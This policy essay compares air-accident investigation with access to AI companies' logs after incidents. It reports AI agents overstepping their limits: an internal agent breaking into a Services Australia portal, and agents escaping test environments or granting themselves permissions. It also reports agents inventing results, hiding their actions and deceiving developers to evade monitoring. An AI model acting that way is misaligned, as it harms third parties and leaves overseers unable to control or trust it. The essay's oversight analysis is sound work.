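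In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, leads the investigation. The recording goes through these stages:

1. The airline immediately notifies the NTSB of an accident, or of certain serious incidents such as a fire in flight.
2. The airline preserves the wreckage and the recorders until the NTSB takes custody of them.
3. At the NTSB's laboratory, a small group listens to the recording and writes a transcript. It usually includes people from the airline and the manufacturer, who can identify voices and sounds.
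4. The NTSB publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Federal law forbids it to release the audio.
5. A litigant who wants more has to persuade a judge, who reviews the material in private. The judge can release it only if a fair trial requires it, and must restrict its use to that case.

In an NTSB accident investigation, the airline and the manufacturer take part because they know the aircraft best, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the NTSB chooses the questions. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose most of the questions.

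US law also limits how the evidence can be used to assign blame. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses pilots and airlines, does not use voice recordings to fine an airline or suspend a pilot. Neither side in a lawsuit for damages can use the NTSB's final report as evidence, although both can use its investigators' factual reports. If the Attorney General concludes, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that someone may have caused the crash through an intentional crime, the FBI takes over as the lead investigator.

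Even this system can lose the recording. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody cut the power before it recorded over the accident. Later that year Congress passed a law requiring 25-hour recorders.

### Where the comparison fails

Investigators should open as little as possible of an AI company's log, because it contains the conversations of millions of people. A cockpit voice recorder picks up a few professionals at work on one flight, and they know it is running, so investigators can hear the whole recording without intruding on many people. Regulators also prescribe the recorder's recording length, channels and crash protection, so a properly equipped laboratory can read it, while AI companies do not yet share a log format.

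Plane crashes are also hard to overlook, but the hypothetical bank learned of its misdirected email only when the auditor called. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A rule that opened logs only after an automated alert would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, though mature high-risk industries routinely record them.

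Separating cause from blame fits AI only partly. One reason for doing so is that pilots may stop speaking freely if their words can be used to punish them. An AI agent has no career to protect, though the clerk who gives it instructions does. An air crash also leaves wreckage, radar data and maintenance records for claimants to use, whereas the log may be the only evidence of what an agent did. If the law kept the log out of court altogether, the people whose details were in the bank's file could lose any chance of compensation. The American rule that lets a judge release more when a fair trial requires it would suit them better than a complete ban.

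The table compares American practice in aviation with terms that might work for the bank's log.

| Decision | Air accident | The bank's log |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers access | An accident or a listed serious incident | A reported harm, or a complaint with some evidence behind it |
| Who authorises it | The law gives the NTSB custody | The supervisor can order preservation, but a court or second key holder must agree to opening |
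| How much opens | The whole recording, in a laboratory | The clerk's session first, then others that it points to |
| Who learns of it | The airline and manufacturer at once, and the public through the transcript | The bank and the AI company at once, and the people harmed as soon as secrecy is unnecessary |
| What the contents may be for | Finding the cause, with limited use in court | Finding the cause and compensating victims, but not unrelated police work |
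| Who checks the investigator | The parties, who can submit their own analysis, and readers of the public docket | A court or ombudsman with a full record of each opening |

Opening a session log needs a higher threshold than preserving it. An order to preserve the log doesn't show its contents to anyone new, so a supervisor could issue one within hours on thin evidence. Opening the log exposes people's data and can wait a day or two for a second approval. Cryptographers have designed auditable warrants that could help reveal unauthorised openings.

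### Eighty-three days before anyone told Services Australia

None of these terms helps a victim who doesn't know an incident has occurred. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

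| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

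OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the first 54 days are understandable. The next 29 days are much harder to excuse. The company may have wanted to check its findings, but Services Australia could have begun its own checks in the meantime. OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for nearly 36 hours. The Australian government added to the delay by taking nine days to inform its senior officials. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for the late disclosure.

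In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, and offered to supply supporting evidence. Services Australia could check that account against its own server logs if it still had them. Logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted in July, before OpenAI documented the breach. Until 10 September, the agency had no reason to preserve anything and did not know that OpenAI had a log it could request. A duty to notify victims within a few days would have helped the agency more than holding a share of any key to OpenAI's log.

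### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
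- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours.

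Neither law gives the state a right to read interaction logs or requires the developer to preserve them. An attorney general who wants the logs has to use other powers, such as subpoenas, which several states have sent to OpenAI.

The definition would also miss most of the incidents that have attracted attention. The Medicare breach injured nobody and, as far as the published documents show, did not involve deceiving OpenAI, so it was probably not reportable, and the bank's email certainly would not be. Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, and California's 15 days had started on 12 August, OpenAI could have waited until 27 August and then told an office in California rather than the agency in Australia. Lawmakers had good reason to keep the definition narrow, because a state office could be overwhelmed by trivial reports, but a duty to notify the victim would not burden that office.

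### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals go further. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

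Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

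The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would matter most for logs. A government employee already inside OpenAI in August might have learned of the Medicare breach when the security team did, and would have had no commercial reason to wait. Liability to third parties would also give people outside any contract, such as the supplier's employee in the bank's file, a clearer claim. But neither measure sets rules for opening logs. Evaluators sent to test models would need explicit authority to read a customer's session, and without limits that authority could become the kind of permanent government access that cryptographers have warned against since the 1990s.

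### METR's plan for finding root causes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. It proposes that AI companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

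METR had reason to expect more incidents. Its May report on frontier risks had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped their test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

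In the proposed investigation, investigators would establish what the agents did: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would also look for the origin of the behaviour, and ask whether particular training runs had rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned repairs would remove the cause.

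An interaction log can answer much of the first part and little of the second. METR therefore asks for several other kinds of access:

- Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- They need complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident.
- They need to interview staff.
- They should be able to have an AI model search the training data for similar incidents and count them.

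To investigate even more deeply, the company could retrain the model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not run the main model involved, and their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a quick, narrow one first to establish the basic facts. This is close to aviation practice, in which investigators publish a preliminary report long before the final one. Because the full investigation could take so long, the company has to preserve the model as well as the log. Unlike the NTSB, METR's investigators would have no legal power. The company would decide which incidents were serious enough to investigate and could refuse any request.

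The plan suits misbehaviour that starts with the model. The bank's supervisor might need only the log of one session and a copy of the model version to find that an invoice had misled the agent. Searching the training data for the source of that weakness would make more sense after the same failure appeared at several firms.

### Outside assessors who stay

Investigators who arrive after an incident have to negotiate access while the evidence ages. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises before any incident had occurred.

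Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

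OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each agreement starts from a topic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

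| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with access comparable to an employee's | Four agreed claims about subversion | OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment |
| More access | Not tied to a short list of records | OpenAI must agree before substantive talks with staff it has not approved | Transluce can ask, and OpenAI decides |
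| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

METR has a narrower role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model using rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contract job.

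Apollo Research cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. After an incident, an employee who knew that a log was incomplete could alert Apollo, but readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also leave out some important cases. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and so was one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in.

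These assessors study models, training and monitoring rather than customers' sessions, so they would have no reason to look at the bank's log. They could still help an investigator, because they already have screened staff and secure equipment on site and know which records the company keeps. An agreement could give them one further right, to order that records be preserved on the day they hear of an incident.

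### Who sees what the company redacts

Anthropic keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The two reasons deserve different weight. Disclosing an unrepaired security flaw could cause immediate harm, while disclosing a training method would mostly help competitors, although faster competitors could also increase the risk.

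Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind a published conclusion. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up considerably. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

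Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic redact anything or block publication. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal. With better access in the later review, METR had more to report, and there was more for Anthropic to redact.

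Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on 4 December that the redacted material was too sensitive to share, even with the committee. White conceded that withholding it would make METR's findings hard for outsiders to check, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

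Critics of OpenAI's terms object more to the limits on what assessors can see. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

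Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. A first pilot can reasonably be narrow, but an incident investigator could not work under the same terms, because the relevant record may be one that nobody thought to include.

Another weakness is that an assessor has some reason to be selective about which disputes it raises with a company it depends on for income or for permission to return. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI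 covers the computing costs.

Aviation investigations separate access from publication. The NTSB's investigators hear the entire cockpit recording, while the public gets only the relevant parts of a transcript. The companies' reasons for secrecy mostly support limiting publication. They are much weaker grounds for withholding evidence from an official investigator who is bound to confidentiality and has secure premises. OpenAI has already accepted part of this principle, since Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still belongs to the organisation under assessment. A regulator that also received the unredacted findings could tell the public whether the redactions had hidden anything important.
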